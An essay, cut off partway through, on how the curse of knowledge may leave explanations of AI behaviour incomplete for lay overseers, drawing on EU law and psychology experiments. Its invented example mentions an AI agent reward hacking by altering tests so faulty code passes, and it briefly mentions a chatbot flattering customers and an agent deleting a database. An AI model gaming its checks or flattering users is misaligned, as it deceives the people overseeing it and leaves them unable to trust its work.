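# The Curse of Knowledge in Explanations of AI Behaviour, and How to Test for It with Naive Readers

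## What a lay overseer needs from an explanation

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of informed people to overestimate what less informed people know or will infer. It may matter a good deal in artificial intelligence (AI), because the people who understand an AI system are often not the people who decide what to do about it. The decision-makers depend on explanations of model behaviour, meaning any account of what a system did or why, written by a person or generated by a model. If the writers misjudge their readers, these accounts may lack what the readers need, and the writers would have trouble noticing.

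A lay overseer is a person without AI training who must approve, question, report or stop what an AI system does. For example, a loan officer who works with a credit-scoring model has to decide case by case whether to follow the score. The loan applicant has to decide whether to accept a refusal, contest it or ask for a correction. A board member decides whether the company should launch a system, often from a few pages of summary. An auditor without technical training decides whether the company's records support its claims about the system, which includes noticing what is missing from them.

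### What EU law provides

The European Union's AI Act has provisions for the loan officer and for the applicant. These provisions concern "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses of AI in credit and recruitment.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the habit of relying too readily on a machine's output. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The powers to override and stop are of little use to an operator who cannot interpret the output and so cannot know when to use them. Article 14 contains no test of whether the operator understood.

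Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision from the deployer, the organisation that used the system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), holds that such explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or going to court. The person therefore has a fairly definite task, which is to work out whether there are grounds for a challenge and what they are.

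As of December 2026, neither provision has practical force. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 and the other main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly.

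Article 86 is in a different chapter and kept its date, so formally it already applies. But the rules that define which systems count as high-risk are among those postponed, so the right does not cover any systems yet. The European Commission made this point about the draft regulation in its presentation *AI Omnibus* (2025), and the final text postpones the same sections. In the meantime, people have an equivalent right under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc suggests that Article 86 may remain secondary to the GDPR right even after those rules apply.

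Technical standards for high-risk systems are late. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), only one has appeared, on quality management, so providers have no finished standard for what an overseer's explanation should contain. The July regulation also softened the Act's duty on AI literacy. Companies must support the AI literacy of their staff, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, so writers cannot rely on the law to ensure that their readers have a minimum level of AI literacy.

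### What reaches the overseer

The explanations themselves come in several forms.

- Highlighted inputs mark the parts of an image, a text or a list of facts that counted most towards one output.
- A model's own stated reasons are what a language model writes when someone asks it why it answered or acted as it did, or what it writes while working.
- Descriptions of internal features are short labels that researchers, or other models, attach to patterns of activity inside a network.
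- Written reports include incident reports, test summaries and memos, by staff or by a model.
- System cards are the documents, often long, in which a developer sets out a model's test results, limits and safeguards at release.

Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* that SHAP is the most common technique for explaining single decisions. It gives each input a number for how far that input pushed the prediction up or down. Developers often use such techniques to find faults in their own models, and the output makes most sense to people who do that work professionally. Abba Omar and colleagues report that end users seldom want technical detail, because they expect not to understand it. They would rather know that a model is in use, what data it draws on, and whether outsiders have audited it.

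That is useful evidence about what people want, but they may also need information they don't know to ask for, such as a baseline.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, figures included. A company has built an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps by itself, and plans to release it to customers. A manager with no AI training must approve the deployment or delay it. The engineers send the manager one sentence:

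> The agent's reward hacking rose to 8% after RL because the grader was under-specified.

The engineers see nothing wrong with it. To use it, the manager would have to know all of this already:

| In the sentence | What the manager must already know |
|---|---|
| "agent" | The system acts without waiting for approval at each step, so a mistake can have effects before anyone sees it. |
| "reward hacking" | The system found ways to score well without doing the job, for instance by altering a test so that faulty code passes. |
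| "rose to 8%" | 8% of what: test runs, tasks, or only the hardest tasks? What was the figure before, and what do comparable systems show? |
| "RL" | Reinforcement learning is training in which a system attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. |
| "grader" | This is the program or model that gives out those scores. |
| "under-specified" | The grader's rules left out part of what the engineers wanted, so bad work could earn full marks. |
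| (no words) | Will the agent do this to customers, and what would it cost them? Can the engineers fix it, and how long would that take? |

A glossary would explain the technical terms, but it would not help with the 8% or with the last row, where there is no word to look up. A manager could make the right decision about the release only by luck. One might approve it because 92% sounds like a good mark, and another might delay it because "hacking" suggests that somebody broke in.

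### Complete for a reader

An explanation is complete for a reader if, together with what they already know, it lets them do the task it is meant for. An omission is something the reader needs and the text lacks, such as a definition, a step, a comparison figure, a limit or a consequence. Both depend on the reader as well as the text. An engineer who knows last month's figure and only wants to know which component to repair can act on the sentence about the grader as it stands, so for that engineer it has no omissions.

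In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of explanations in general. They say a good explanation fits the recipient's mental model, and that the fit depends on the recipient, their goal and the circumstances. They conclude that finding a "good" explanation is, for now, an ill-defined problem. Completeness is narrower and easier to handle, because once the reader and the task are specified, whether the reader can do the task is a matter of fact.

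Completeness is easy to confuse with faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches what produced the model's behaviour. If the loose grader did cause the reward hacking, the engineers' sentence is faithful, but the manager still cannot use it, and adding definitions could help. If the agent instead picked up the habit elsewhere, say from examples in an earlier stage of training, the sentence is unfaithful. Definitions would then only help the manager understand something false, and the engineers would need to correct the cause they gave.

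Martens and colleagues also give a less innocent hypothetical example. After an accident with a self-driving car, the manufacturer blames poor road conditions and human error and leaves out the car's delayed braking. Everything in the statement can be correct, but anyone who has to decide whether the cars should stay on the road is missing the main fact.

Researchers often assess explanations by simulatability, which is how well someone given an explanation can predict what the model will do on new inputs. A reader can predict well and still lack what they need to make a decision. For example, the manager might correctly predict that the agent will exploit loose graders but have no idea whether that is a reason to delay.

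Readability is a separate matter. The engineers could have written, "The AI cheated more after its last training, because we marked its work badly." A twelve-year-old could follow that sentence, but it gives no baseline or consequence, and it also leaves out the 8%. One version of the policy that Abba Omar and colleagues gave to student developers required texts for untrained users to stay at an eighth-grade reading level. That rule is sensible, and the policy was right to include separate rules about content, because a text can meet the reading level and still omit the most important fact.

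More text does not make an explanation more complete. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that sends a rejected loan applicant a SHAP list of the 100 most important features. A single sentence saying that the system would have accepted the application if the applicant's income had been $200 higher would have been more useful. This is a counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the input that would have changed the output. It is nearly complete for an applicant who wants to know how to get the loan.

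An explanation that tells a rejected loan applicant almost everything they need to reapply may be useless to the same applicant deciding whether to sue. In one hypothetical case, the bank tells the applicant that the system would have approved the loan given a different income, job tenure and loan size, but doesn't disclose that it would also have approved the loan had the applicant been male. Both counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, but the bank has left out the one that matters for a discrimination claim.

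This is why no explanation is complete for everyone. Detail that developers find useful may overwhelm end users, as Martens and colleagues point out, while a simplified version may not give regulators what they need. A fact does not help the manager decide if the manager cannot find it or recognise it as important, so a very long document that includes everything may be complete for few readers besides patient specialists.

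### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about the curse of knowledge in AI oversight runs as follows.

1. Informed people misjudge what others know.
2. Because of this, they leave out of their texts things that their readers need.
3. Both of these hold for those who explain AI systems, including language models that generate explanations.
4. Readers do not repair the omissions, so their decisions suffer.

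The conclusion needs all four claims, and each needs its own evidence. People might misjudge their readers in a laboratory but still write adequate reports, because a template or an editor catches the gaps. Developers might leave out a lot without doing harm, if overseers ask about what is missing.

Writers can leave things out for reasons other than misjudging their readers. The car manufacturer in the example above leaves out the brakes precisely because it knows what its readers don't know. A bank may withhold an income threshold because the figure is a trade secret, and haste and page limits also produce gaps. A missing fact is therefore weak evidence of the curse of knowledge until someone has ruled out these other causes. Showing a writer how a puzzled reader misread the text might correct an honest misjudgement, but it would not fix a deliberate omission.

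Some early evidence suggests that the problem extends to people who explain AI. Abba Omar and colleagues judged most of their student developers' explanations largely inscrutable to non-technical users, and attributed this partly to a failure to imagine what such readers need. That failure is close to the curse of knowledge, but it is their interpretation of the results. It is not obvious that a language model misjudges a reader in the way an engineer does. A model could produce the same gaps by imitating text that experts wrote for one another.

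The premise about readers is the one with practical consequences. Martens and colleagues describe a credit officer who receives SHAP values for 20 features, does not know what the values mean, and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. The officer is hypothetical, so the example shows how the harm could happen but not how often it does. Readers also differ in how easily they can fill a gap in an explanation. The manager can write back "8% of what?" and have an answer within the hour, which is harder for a rejected applicant with a form letter. Both must first notice that something is missing, which is difficult because, as Martens and colleagues warn, an explanation can leave people believing they understand a system when they do not.

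## The curse of knowledge and how large it is

The argument's first premise is that informed people misjudge what others know. Psychologists and economists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly on students, with trivia questions, puzzles and company reports. They have defined the bias exactly, but its size is harder to settle because it varies a lot between tasks.

### The formula

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, introduced the term, which Robin Hogarth had suggested to them, and wrote the bias as a formula:

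> E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

- X is whatever people are trying to forecast, such as a company's earnings per share.
- I₀ is what the less informed person knows.
- I₁ is what the better informed person knows. It includes everything in I₀ and something more.
- E stands for expectation, the best forecast someone can make from the information after the vertical bar. E(X | I₀) is therefore the less informed person's forecast, and E(X | I₁) is the better informed person's.
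- E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] is a forecast of a forecast. It is what the better informed person thinks the less informed person will predict.
- w is the bias index. It measures how far that guess drifts from the less informed person's real forecast towards the better informed person's own.

Ideally w is 0. The less informed person's forecast depends only on I₀, and the better informed person has all of I₀, so the better informed person can work out the forecast from I₀ and ignore everything else they know. Probability theorists call this rule the law of iterated expectations. Suppose a company earned more than usual because a rival's factory burned down in October. The fire has no bearing on what an analyst predicted in January.

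The law assumes that the informed person knows what is in I₀ and how the other person reasons from it. Outside a laboratory, the informed person rarely knows both. The truth can then be a clue to what the other person believes, since people are somewhat more likely to believe a thing if it is true. A small pull towards one's own knowledge might therefore be reasonable. But sensible use of extra information should make estimates better on average, or at least no worse, so the pull is a bias when it makes them worse.

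Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals company, earned $3.66 a share in 1980. The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose people who did not know the result had forecast $3.40 on average, and someone who did know it guesses that they forecast $3.53. That guess is 13 cents too high. The actual earnings were 26 cents above the average forecast, so w is 13/26, or 0.5. A guess of $3.40 would have given a w of 0, and a guess of $3.66 a w of 1.

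The index is unreliable when the two forecasts are nearly equal. If the uninformed forecast had been $3.65, a guess one cent too high would have counted as complete bias.

### The earnings experiment

Camerer and colleagues gave 51 students at the Wharton business school reports on eight real but little-known companies, including Diamond Shamrock. Each report came from Value Line, an investment research service, and contained the company's earnings for the 1970s and an assessment of its prospects. The students forecast each company's earnings per share for 1980 and received a dollar for every forecast within 10% of the true figure.

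Two months later, other students got the same reports with the true 1980 earnings filled in and had to predict the forecasters' average. Eighteen of them, in two groups of nine, did this while trading certificates that paid out that average, so a trader who could ignore the true earnings stood to make money. Another 32, MBA students in Chicago, did not trade. They wrote down their predictions and received a dollar for each one within 10%.

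The estimates of both the traders and the Chicago students shifted towards the true earnings. Market prices settled between the forecasters' average and the real result, and Camerer and colleagues statistically rejected both w = 0 and w = 1.

The Diamond Shamrock report illustrates how this might happen. It said that an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. Earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66. The remark about the 30 cents stands out to someone who knows that earnings rose, and that person would naturally suppose that the forecasters noticed it too, though for them it was one remark among many.

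To test whether students are simply bad at guessing other students' forecasts, Camerer and colleagues asked 31 more Chicago students to predict the forecasters' average without knowing the true earnings. Their predictions scattered randomly around the actual average, so knowing the results caused the drift.

Of the 32 Chicago students who knew the results, 13 learned the forecasters' real average after every guess, and they were about as biased as the 19 who did not. Camerer and colleagues conclude that neither incentives nor feedback reduces the bias. Their comparison supports only the conclusion about feedback, and with such small groups it could easily have missed a modest improvement. It doesn't test incentives, because all 32 students had a dollar at stake on each guess. They were still biased, but unpaid students might have been more so.

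Trading reduced the bias to about half that of the Chicago students, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Camerer and colleagues attribute the reduction to the less biased traders, who seemed to know they were less biased and made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers. Memos about AI systems aren't traded in a market, so if an engineer misjudges what a manager knows, no rival profits from correcting the mistake.

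### Predicting what others will work out

Forecasting a forecast is an unusual task. People who explain things usually have to estimate whether someone else will know a fact or be able to work it out.

The most famous demonstration is in *The rocky road from actions to intentions* (Newton, 1990), a Stanford doctoral thesis. Some participants tapped the rhythm of a well-known song on a table, and others tried to name it. The commonly quoted figures come from popular retellings, such as The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, a sermon illustration. In that version, the tappers chose from 25 songs and tapped 120 in all, and the listeners named three (2.5%). The tappers had expected the songs to be obvious.

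Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, ran a test that is easier to put on the scale of w. They showed 66 business students short clips in which two almost identical pictures alternated, with a white flash between them. In one clip, the shadow of a helicopter appeared and disappeared. Such changes are hard to spot at first but obvious once someone points them out.

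Each student saw one clip without any hint, and only 20% found the change. They guessed, on average, that 30% of their uninformed classmates would find it. For another clip, where the instructions gave the change away, they guessed 58%.

We can calculate w from this by scoring a person who finds the change as 1 and a person who does not as 0. The informed judgement is then 100% and the average uninformed one is 20%, so a guess of 58% gives a w of (58 − 20)/(100 − 20), or about 0.48. But students without a hint were also too optimistic, and the same calculation gives about 0.13 for them. Knowing the change therefore accounts for roughly 0.35 of the 0.48. The rest is ordinary optimism, which anyone who measures the bias without an uninformed comparison group will mistake for the curse of knowledge.

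#### Paying to be worse at it

Loewenstein and colleagues also tested whether people anticipate the problem. With a third clip, each student received an envelope that revealed the change, and could open it by giving up a 50-cent bonus. The only possible benefit was a better guess about their classmates, which could win them up to $10. Nineteen of the 66 students opened the envelope. They guessed 55% on average and none won anything, while those who left it shut made an average of $1.49.

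There are two reasons for caution. The harm did not appear among students who saw the envelope clip last, after two others, so experience may help. Loewenstein and colleagues also acknowledge that putting a price on information can make it look valuable.

In another of their experiments, the information was free. Students predicted how long someone else would need to solve a puzzle, and earned more for longer predictions as long as they did not overshoot. Those who knew the solution predicted 216 seconds on average, and those who didn't know it predicted 281. The 14 people who attempted the puzzles spent 422 seconds on average, including eight who had not solved theirs by the ten-minute limit. Both groups therefore underestimated the time on average, and knowing the solution made the underestimate larger.

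Another 53 students could tie their own pay to a predictor's, and 33 chose one who knew the solution, which is only marginally different from chance. Their expectations favoured informed predictors more clearly. They thought informed predictors would earn $3.43 and uninformed ones $2.77, but the actual averages were $1.46 and $1.77.

Loewenstein and colleagues gave 59 students a similar choice six times, this time charging a small fee for an informed guesser. About a third of the students still paid it in the third and fourth rounds. By then they had begun to see the true success rate after each choice, and in the last round 19% paid. So people can learn not to pay for an informed guesser, at least when someone keeps showing them the right answer. Few organisations give that kind of feedback to the person choosing who writes an explanation.

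#### Real experts

In all these experiments, the "informed" people had learned one fact a few minutes earlier. Expertise is different because it builds up over years, and experts may no longer remember what it was like not to have it.

Pamela Hinds's 1999 study of experts comes closer to that situation. Loewenstein and colleagues report that expert users of a telephone headset were worse than people with intermediate experience at predicting how long novices would take to learn the basics. This suggests that the best judge of a beginner's difficulties may be someone who had them recently. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that the most knowledgeable person may be the wrong one to write the manual, but that depends on whether misjudging readers also changes what people write.

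Loewenstein and colleagues warn against generalising from their tasks to all others. Their tasks were pictures with a hidden change and puzzles that need a flash of insight, where the answer looks obvious once you have it. Trivia questions are often different, because learning a surprising answer can help you realise that few people will know it.

### Why it happens

Psychologists have two main explanations for the curse of knowledge. One is that people fail to set their knowledge aside. They start from their own point of view and adjust for the other person knowing less, but stop adjusting too soon.

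The other explanation is that people mistake familiarity for common knowledge. When something comes to mind easily, they take that ease as a sign that everybody knows it. If so, they may never try to correct for their knowledge, because nothing alerts them that others don't share it.

The engineers who wrote to their manager about "reward hacking" may have failed to set their knowledge aside, which would mean they remembered that the manager has no AI training but still did not simplify enough. In that case, a reminder that the manager is not an engineer might help. If the cause was familiarity instead, they had used the phrase so often that it felt like ordinary English, and it did not occur to them to simplify it. The reminder would then do little, and they would need someone to point out the phrase.

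In 2017, Susan Birch and colleagues separated the two explanations by showing students questions in advance without the answers. When these students later estimated how many of their peers would know the answers, they gave higher figures than students seeing the questions for the first time. They had no answer to set aside, so familiarity alone must be able to produce the error. This does not rule out the other explanation, and both processes could be at work in the same person.

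Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, had people repeatedly estimate what others knew while learning the material themselves. In the first of four experiments, 131 students went through 40 trivia questions three times. Each time, they answered each question, saw the correct answer, and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. A separate group of 100 students had already answered the questions without preparation and got 44% right on average.

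The estimates averaged 53% in the first round and 57% in the third. After rounding, the overestimate grew from 9 percentage points to 12, so w rose from about 0.16 to a little over 0.2. Some of the overestimate may be an artefact, because Tullis and Feder counted misspelt answers as wrong, so the share of novices who knew the answers was probably above 44%. The spelling rule cannot explain why the overestimate grew, though. In the second experiment, Tullis and Feder withheld the answers to half of the questions, and the overestimate did not grow for those questions.

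Learning also made the students slightly worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. The correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49 over the three rounds. Students still ranked the questions better when they had seen the answers than when they had not, but seeing the answers also raised their estimates of how many people would know them.

Tullis and Feder found that as students learned, they relied less on their own experience, such as whether they could answer a question and how fast. They were right to do so, because their experience was becoming a worse guide to what novices know. If the cause were a failure to set knowledge aside, they should have relied on it more. In the fourth experiment, with 352 students, half gave their estimates before answering the questions themselves. This reduced their reliance on their own performance but did not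 make them better at telling hard questions from easy ones. Tullis and Feder conclude that the main problem is a lack of good clues about what novices know.

That conclusion is plausible, but the fourth experiment does not fully fit it. Both groups still gave their own performance too much weight, about 0.5 on a scale where its real usefulness was about 0.35. The conclusion also covers only the ranking of questions, while the first premise is about the overestimate itself. Tullis and Feder say they cannot tell from their data which explanation of the overestimate is right.

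They also point out that their students could easily trace what they knew to the study session they had just finished. It is likely harder for someone with years of experience to work out which parts of their knowledge are unusual.

### Three related biases

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think you could have predicted an outcome once you know it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe it as a version of the curse of knowledge within one person, since the less informed party is your own past self. Camerer and colleagues expect hindsight bias to make people too harsh on decisions that turned out badly. An investigator who knows that an AI agent deleted a database may find the earlier warning signs in the log obvious, and blame the operator for missing them.

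The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many people share your opinions or would behave as you do. It can occur even when everyone has the same information. For example, two people can read the same report, disagree about it, and each believe that most readers would agree with them.

The two can be hard to tell apart. In the experiment with the alternating pictures, 13 of the 66 students found the change without a hint. They guessed that 63% of their classmates would find it, while the students who missed it guessed 22%. The 13 may have assumed that others are like themselves, or been unable to ignore what they had just seen.

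In the illusion of explanatory depth, people overestimate how well they themselves understand something, such as how a zip works, and discover this when they have to explain it step by step. An engineer who has never worked out why the grader was too lenient may leave the reason out of a report without noticing. The curse of knowledge can leave the same gap, but this engineer cannot fill it by thinking harder about the reader.

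### The effect that shrank

Not every finding in this field has held up well. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) repeated an influential experiment published by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom in 2007.

In the story, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and then rearranges the containers, so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Vicki saw none of this, so she should look in the blue one. Participants say how likely she is to look first in each container.

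Birch and Bloom found that participants who knew the violin was in the red container gave a 34% chance that Vicki would look there first. Participants who knew only that Denise had moved it somewhere gave 23%. Those who knew it was in the purple container, which stood in a less plausible place, gave the red container a 19% chance. They concluded that adults show the curse of knowledge when the location they know about is a plausible one.

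Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven experiments with 3,074 people in total. They measured effects by d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. The effect of knowing that the violin was in the red container, compared with not knowing where it was, fell from a d of 0.47 to 0.20. The effect of plausibility, which compares knowing it was in the red container with knowing it was in the purple one, fell from 0.65 to 0.24. In the largest experiment, with about 300 people per group, people who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container 22%, and people who did not know where the violin was gave it 17%.

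Both effects were still distinguishable from zero when Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt pooled the data. But in one experiment, people who knew the violin was in the purple container also gave the red one a significantly higher chance than people who didn't know where it was, which a pull towards one's own knowledge cannot explain. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt doubt that the task is a good test of egocentrism and suspect effects this small matter little in real life.

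This counts against a broad version of the first premise, in which adults are generally poor at reasoning about people who know less. It bears less directly on the version the argument depends on, because nobody in the violin experiments had to estimate how many people know a fact or would understand a phrase. The story also spelled out exactly what Vicki had missed, whereas an engineer writing to a manager has to notice unprompted that "grader" needs explaining.

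The replication still gives reason to distrust small studies, and some of those above are very small. Camerer and colleagues had 13 students in their feedback group, and Loewenstein and colleagues had 14 people solving puzzles. Tullis and Feder used larger samples and repeatedly found a modest overestimate. A w of around 0.2 seems a fair guess for ordinary facts. For things that look obvious once you know them, w may be nearer 0.5, though part of that is optimism that uninformed people share.

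The first premise therefore holds: people who know an answer tend to overestimate how many others know it or will find it, though not necessarily by much. It is also unclear which figure applies to an explanation of an AI system. Whether a manager knows what "RL" stands for resembles a trivia question, while whether the manager will see that an 8% rate is alarming is more like the example of the helicopter's shadow.

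### Seeing how the listener took it

Telling people about the bias does not seem to remove it. Tullis and Feder cite earlier experiments in which explicit warnings made no difference, and others in which rewards and penalties failed to reduce it in accounting decisions. If people lack clues about what others know, giving them some might be more useful.

Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2021), in *Lifting the curse of knowing*, tested this with 142 students. In one story, Tom goes to a ballroom dancing class where the instructor spends the whole time on attendance lists and forms. Tom then leaves his friend Eileen a voicemail saying he can't think of better ways to spend his Tuesday evenings. The reader knows he is being sarcastic, but Eileen has no reason to think so. Students rated how she would take the message, from 1 (definitely as sincere) to 7 (definitely as sarcastic).

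In half of the stories Tom had enjoyed himself, so the message was sincere. The listener doesn't know how the evening went, so their position is the same in both versions. If students give higher ratings when they know that Tom had a bad time, their own knowledge has affected how they judge the listener's view.

After each rating, one group of students saw how accurate they had been, in messages that ranged from "You are completely right!" to "You are completely wrong!" Another group read what the listener did next. Eileen, for instance, cycles home planning to look for her dancing shoes. A control group read a continuation that gave nothing away. Then everyone rated the same message again, with these average results:

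| What students saw before rating again | Tom had a bad time | Tom had a good time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 3.75 | 3.11 | 0.64 |
| Their accuracy | 1.79 | 1.37 | 0.42 |
| The listener's reaction | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0 |

The gap of 0.64 in the control group is about a tenth of the scale. By this crude measure, it is larger than the five points out of 100 in the largest violin experiment, even though the students knew that Eileen had not been at the class. Imagining how someone will interpret ambiguous words may be harder than remembering where someone left a violin. If so, the voicemails are the better model for written explanations.

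Both kinds of feedback made the second ratings much more accurate, but only the listener's reaction closed the gap. Students who received accuracy scores may have improved by learning something about the test. The right answer was always 1, so a student who kept hearing that they were wrong could lower every rating without thinking any harder about the listener. Damen and colleagues similarly suspect that these students learned how to do the task.

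The listener's reaction, on the other hand, nearly revealed the answer. Someone who reads that Eileen is looking for her dancing shoes hardly needs to take her perspective. Damen and colleagues found the same pattern when they added 90 students who rated each message only once, so the result does not depend on asking people twice. But when students moved on to a new voicemail, those who had read the earlier listeners' reactions went back to judging from their own point of view. Only the students given accuracy scores made better first ratings on later stories.

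This may be why feedback did so little in the earnings experiment, where students learned the forecasters' average for one company and then made a prediction about another. It also limits what a writer can expect from a single test with a reader. If the engineers watched a manager misread their sentence about the grader, they could probably repair that sentence, but they would still have to test their next report with a reader.

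## How knowing more changes what people write

The second premise is that informed people leave out things their readers need because they misjudge what those readers know. Experiments on the curse of knowledge mostly measured people's estimates of what others know, and a bad estimate doesn't necessarily spoil an explanation if the writer follows a good template or the reader can ask questions.

Writers seem to act on their estimates of what readers know. *Is underestimation less detrimental than overestimation?* (Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl, 2007) describes a 1992 experiment by Fussell and Krauss. People estimated how likely a partner was to know the names of various political celebrities, then described the celebrities so that the partner could identify them. How much description they added depended on their estimates. But Fussell and Krauss did not study what happens when the estimates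 are wrong.

### Experts and beginners as teachers

*Bothered by abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001) compared the instructions experts and beginners gave novices for wiring an electronic circuit. The experts used more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. According to *Marketing Ideas* (Warren, Farmer and colleagues, 2021), a typical expert instruction was "close the circuit", while novices better understood instructions like "place the tip of the wire into the connector", which explains how to do the same thing.

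In a second study, novices taught by beginners performed better on the wiring task and reported fewer problems with the instructions. Warren and colleagues report that novices taught by experts made three times more mistakes and took 50% longer.

When the novices tried a different task in the same field, however, those taught by experts did better. Hinds and colleagues suggest that the abstract concepts helped them transfer what they had learned. The same could happen with the manager, who needs concrete facts to decide on this release but will probably read reports on other systems later. A manager who has learned the general idea of reward hacking might recognise it in a chatbot that flatters customers to get good ratings. To teach the manager that idea, the engineers should keep the term and define it.

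These studies show that experts instruct differently, but not that they misjudge novices. An expert may know that the reader is a novice and still not think of the tip of the wire, having stopped noticing it years ago.

### Writing about one's own project

Warren and colleagues asked 47 PhD students in marketing to write two project summaries that other marketing scholars would understand. One was of the project the student had spent the most time on, and the other was of a fellow student's project that they knew but had not worked on. On average, the students rated their familiarity with their own project at 6.5 out of 7 and with the other at 4.0.

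A computer program then scored each summary for clarity, based on how concrete and how common the words were, how often the writer gave examples, and what share of the sentences avoided the passive voice. Warren and colleagues include the passive because it can hide who did what. Their example, "An exclusion manipulation was administered", omits both who administered it and to whom.

The summaries of the students' own projects had a combined score about 0.4 standard deviations lower, which doesn't show whether abstraction, technical language or the passive changed most. The students rated these summaries clearer, at 5.5 out of 7 compared with 4.9 for the others.

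Human ratings did not clearly match the program's results. Two advanced PhD students, who did not know which summary was which, gave the own-project summaries 4.2 out of 7 and the others 4.5, a difference that could easily be chance. Both raters were in marketing, so a lay reader might have noticed more of a difference. But on this evidence, knowing more about a project changed the style of the summaries without clearly making them harder to understand.

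The comparison is also flawed because the students chose which colleague's project to describe, and they may have picked one that was easy to explain or remembered only its simple outline. In a follow-up experiment that avoids this problem, Warren and colleagues taught half of a group of college-educated online workers about research on social exclusion and the other half about an unrelated topic. Everyone then proofread a report on social exclusion. Those who had learned about the subject were less likely to notice which sentences would confuse other readers.

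This result is about checking rather than writing, but it matters for the engineers' sentence. A company that relies on a reviewer to catch omissions will not gain much if the reviewer is another engineer on the same team.

### Experts with the wrong idea of the reader

The most direct test of the second premise changes only what the writer believes about the reader. Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl ran this test with 45 pairs of students. In each pair, a computer science student was the expert and a psychology or humanities student was the layperson. They sat in different rooms and exchanged typed messages. The layperson sent six prepared questions, such as what an FTP server is and why a browser prints only one part of a web page.

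While answering, the expert could see a display of the layperson's computer and internet knowledge on two six-point scales. For a third of the pairs, the display was accurate. For the others, the researchers had moved both ratings up or down by two points. All the laypeople really had a middling level of knowledge, and they took a test on the six questions before and after the conversation. The averages were:

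| Display on the expert's screen | Technical terms used by the expert | Points gained by the layperson, out of 18 | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15.6 | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| Too high | 19.9 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Too low | 11.1 | 6.4 | 2.9 |

Experts who overestimated the layperson's knowledge used more technical terms and more statements that presuppose technical knowledge, such as "FTP is a TCP/IP-based protocol for transferring files between remote computer systems". Their explanations were no shorter than those of the other groups, at about 110 words each, so an explanation can omit a lot without being short.

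Laypeople whose experts overestimated their knowledge learned about a quarter less than those whose experts were well informed about it, even though they asked more questions about words or statements they hadn't understood (2.4 on average, compared with 0.7). This weakens the hope that readers will repair omissions by asking, because the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The expert was available throughout a conversation of about an hour and a half, and the laypeople knew that they would have to show what they had learned. Even so, they sent fewer than four follow-up questions across six topics. Wittwer and colleagues note that they told the laypeople they could ask questions but did not instruct them to.

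#### The cost of explaining too much

Underestimating what laypeople knew harmed their learning about as much as overestimating it. When experts underestimated them, the explanations were easy to follow, and the laypeople asked few questions about unfamiliar words. But these explanations, also 110 words long, covered things the laypeople partly knew already, so there was less to learn. The laypeople tended to ask for more information instead, although this tendency was not statistically significant.

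Wittwer and colleagues review other research that likewise found that readers with little background benefit when someone adds the information the writer assumed they knew. In some studies, though, readers who already knew a fair amount learned more from the harder version of a text, apparently because they had to work out the connections themselves.

The engineers would therefore be wrong to treat every manager as a complete beginner. Experts can also make this mistake without a researcher prompting them. In a 2001 study by Bromme and colleagues, computer experts underestimated how many laypeople knew the more common computer terms. This is the opposite of the curse of knowledge, and it may happen when experts are very conscious of being experts.

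With only 15 pairs in each group, the two losses could be nearly equal by chance. Wittwer and colleagues compared the accurate group with the other two combined and found a significant difference. Their false ratings were off by two points on a six-point scale, so the experiment shows that a large misjudgement of the reader changes the text and reduces what the reader learns. A smaller one, such as the w of about 0.2 for ordinary facts, might do much less harm.

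### Letting writers find out how readers cope

If writers leave things out because they misjudge readers, their texts should improve when they learn how well readers understood them. The psychologists Matthew Traxler and Morton Ann Gernsbacher tested this in the early 1990s with college students, who wrote descriptions of geometric figures. Readers then tried to pick out each figure from a set of similar ones. Half of the writers learned how well their readers had done, and then all the writers revised their descriptions.

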